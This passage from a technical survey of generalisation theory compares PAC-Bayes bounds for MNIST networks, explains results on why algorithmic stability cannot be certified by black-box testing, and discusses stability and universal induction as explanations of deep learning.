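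Maurer and colleagues support the first assumption with a sketch for Bayesian linear regression. As β grows, the part of the divergence that depends on the labels stays constant, while the rest grows without limit. Both ratios therefore approach 1, so in the limit they agree but no longer separate true labels from random ones. The useful bounds come from finite temperatures, where the ratios differ from 1.

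LeNet-5, which has about 100,000 parameters and fits random labels poorly, has the smallest factor, 0.08. When the training error on random labels stays near 1/2, even a small divergence gives a bound of 1/2, so the calibration permits a large reduction. If the training error on the true labels was close to zero, removing the factor would raise LeNet-5's bound from 0.038 to about 0.37.

Maurer and colleagues compare their results for all ten digits and the full MNIST training set with those of Pérez-Ortiz and co-workers, who train networks to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. For each architecture, the table includes two of the training objectives used by Pérez-Ortiz and co-workers, the one with the lowest bound and the one with the lowest test error.

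| Architecture | Method | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Maurer and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.247 |
| Fully connected | Pérez-Ortiz, lowest bound | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| Fully connected | Pérez-Ortiz, lowest test error | 0.029 | 0.552 |
| Convolutional | Maurer and colleagues | 0.018 | 0.203 |
| Convolutional | Pérez-Ortiz, lowest bound | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| Convolutional | Pérez-Ortiz, lowest test error | 0.015 | 0.365 |

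The bounds of Pérez-Ortiz and co-workers hold at a stated confidence, whereas those of Maurer and colleagues rely on the heuristic calibration. The calibration rule is also stated for two classes, and with ten equally likely classes the expected error on random labels is 0.9 instead of 1/2. The 10,000 MNIST test images give much tighter bounds than either method. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.012 to the test error, which bounds the expected errors of the two SGLD networks by 0.046 and 0.030.

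### Whether data can certify stability

When no proof of stability exists for a network, retraining it a finite number of times gives only a lower bound on a supremum such as γ or c_A, equal to the largest change observed. A single pair of neighbouring samples can therefore show that a claimed value is too small, but no finite number of runs can confirm it.

*Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) shows that even an average form of stability is hard to confirm. The paper calls an algorithm stable if removing one of n training examples changes the prediction at a new point by more than ε with probability at most p. A tester has N examples and may run the algorithm on any data, real or invented, but sees only its outputs. The test must be valid for every algorithm and distribution, meaning that it certifies an unstable algorithm as stable with probability at most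 α.

The proof idea is to hide an instability where the tester will not find it. Take a perfectly stable algorithm and alter it so that its predictions move far away whenever a training set of size n contains one special value. Alter the distribution so that this value turns up in a sample of size n with probability just above p. The altered algorithm is unstable. But the tester's N examples miss the special value with probability about (1 − p)^(N/n), and if the data are real numbers, the tester has no chance of guessing it. All results then look the same as for the stable algorithm. Hence even a perfectly stable algorithm passes the test with probability at most

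α(1 − p)^(−N/n).

With α = 0.05, p = 0.1 and N = n, this is 0.056, barely better than ignoring the data and issuing a certificate at random 5% of the time. Reliably certifying a perfectly stable algorithm takes about 29 separate samples of size n, or 290,000 examples when n = 10,000. Anyone with that much data would want to train on all of it, which would make N equal to n again.

In *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024), Luo and Barber examine whether the obstacle disappears when the data can take only finitely many values, since a tester could then in principle try every possible training set. They prove that with limited data, such exhaustive search is essentially the only test valid for all algorithms, so the obstacle remains when computation is limited. The hidden-value argument shows why. If an example can take M values and the tester feeds at most B values to the algorithm in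 total, the tester misses a randomly chosen special value with probability at least 1 − B/M. For example, answers to 30 yes-or-no questions allow about a billion combinations, and a tester who trains 1,000 times on 10,000 examples tries at most 1% of them.

Both results assume that the tester knows nothing about how the algorithm works. The proof for the penalised minimiser avoids these limits because it uses the algorithm's definition and needs no data. Bagging avoids them because it makes even an unknown algorithm stable on average by construction. The limits do apply to someone who retrains a neural network on overlapping subsets of one dataset and finds that its predictions hardly change. This finding is evidence about the network on those data, but it doesn't guarantee stability without further assumptions.

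### Stability as an explanation of deep learning

Large networks generalise well on real data although they can fit random labels. One objection to explaining this by stability is that it only restates the fact. The objection is correct for on-average replace-one stability, which equals the mean generalisation gap by the exchange identity. The experiments of Harutyunyan and colleagues come close to the same situation, because they use the same training runs to estimate both the information and the gap.

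Hardt and colleagues, the best-known defenders of stability as an explanation for SGD, derive uniform stability from step sizes and the number of steps, without using any test error. Their derivation attributes generalisation to the small influence each example has on the path of training, and it predicts what will happen if one trains for longer. But this defence is limited. By the random-label argument, any procedure that always trains until it fits the data has γ ≥ 1/2, and for non-convex losses the known bounds require step sizes that shrink faster than those in common use.

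*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026) accepts that stability can guarantee a small generalisation gap, but objects that nothing in the definition of stability favours one kind of hypothesis over another. It makes the same objection to VC dimension and PAC-Bayes bounds, which do not change under suitable relabellings of the data and the hypotheses.

The relabelling argument also works for uniform stability. Given a stable classification algorithm for yes-or-no labels and a fixed list of inputs chosen at random, we can build a second algorithm that flips the training labels on the listed inputs, runs the first algorithm, and flips its predictions on the same inputs. The second algorithm has the same γ. On real photographs, however, the flipped labels look random, so its training error will be high. Stability explains why both algorithms have a small generalisation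 gap, but not why the first also has a low training error.

How serious this is depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a guarantee can measure the training error and add the bound on the gap without knowing why the training error is low, but explaining why networks succeed on new tasks requires an account of which patterns they learn easily. The paper bases its account on Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that averages over all computer programs and gives short ones more weight. It proves that a rival predictor can do substantially better only if the rival's code already contains information about the data. The theorem covers logarithmic loss, and no computer can run the predictor exactly, so it gives no error bound for a trained network. The paper describes the evidence that real networks behave this way as preliminary.

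The temperature curves of Maurer and colleagues connect the two accounts. For a Gibbs distribution, the area that controls the bound is at most ln(1/p), where p is the probability under π of parameters that fit the training data perfectly. A bias towards simple functions would make p larger for data with a simple pattern. The universal induction paper cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. If such a function fits 8,000 examples and p is e^(−250), the area is at most 250 and the bound is again 0.032.
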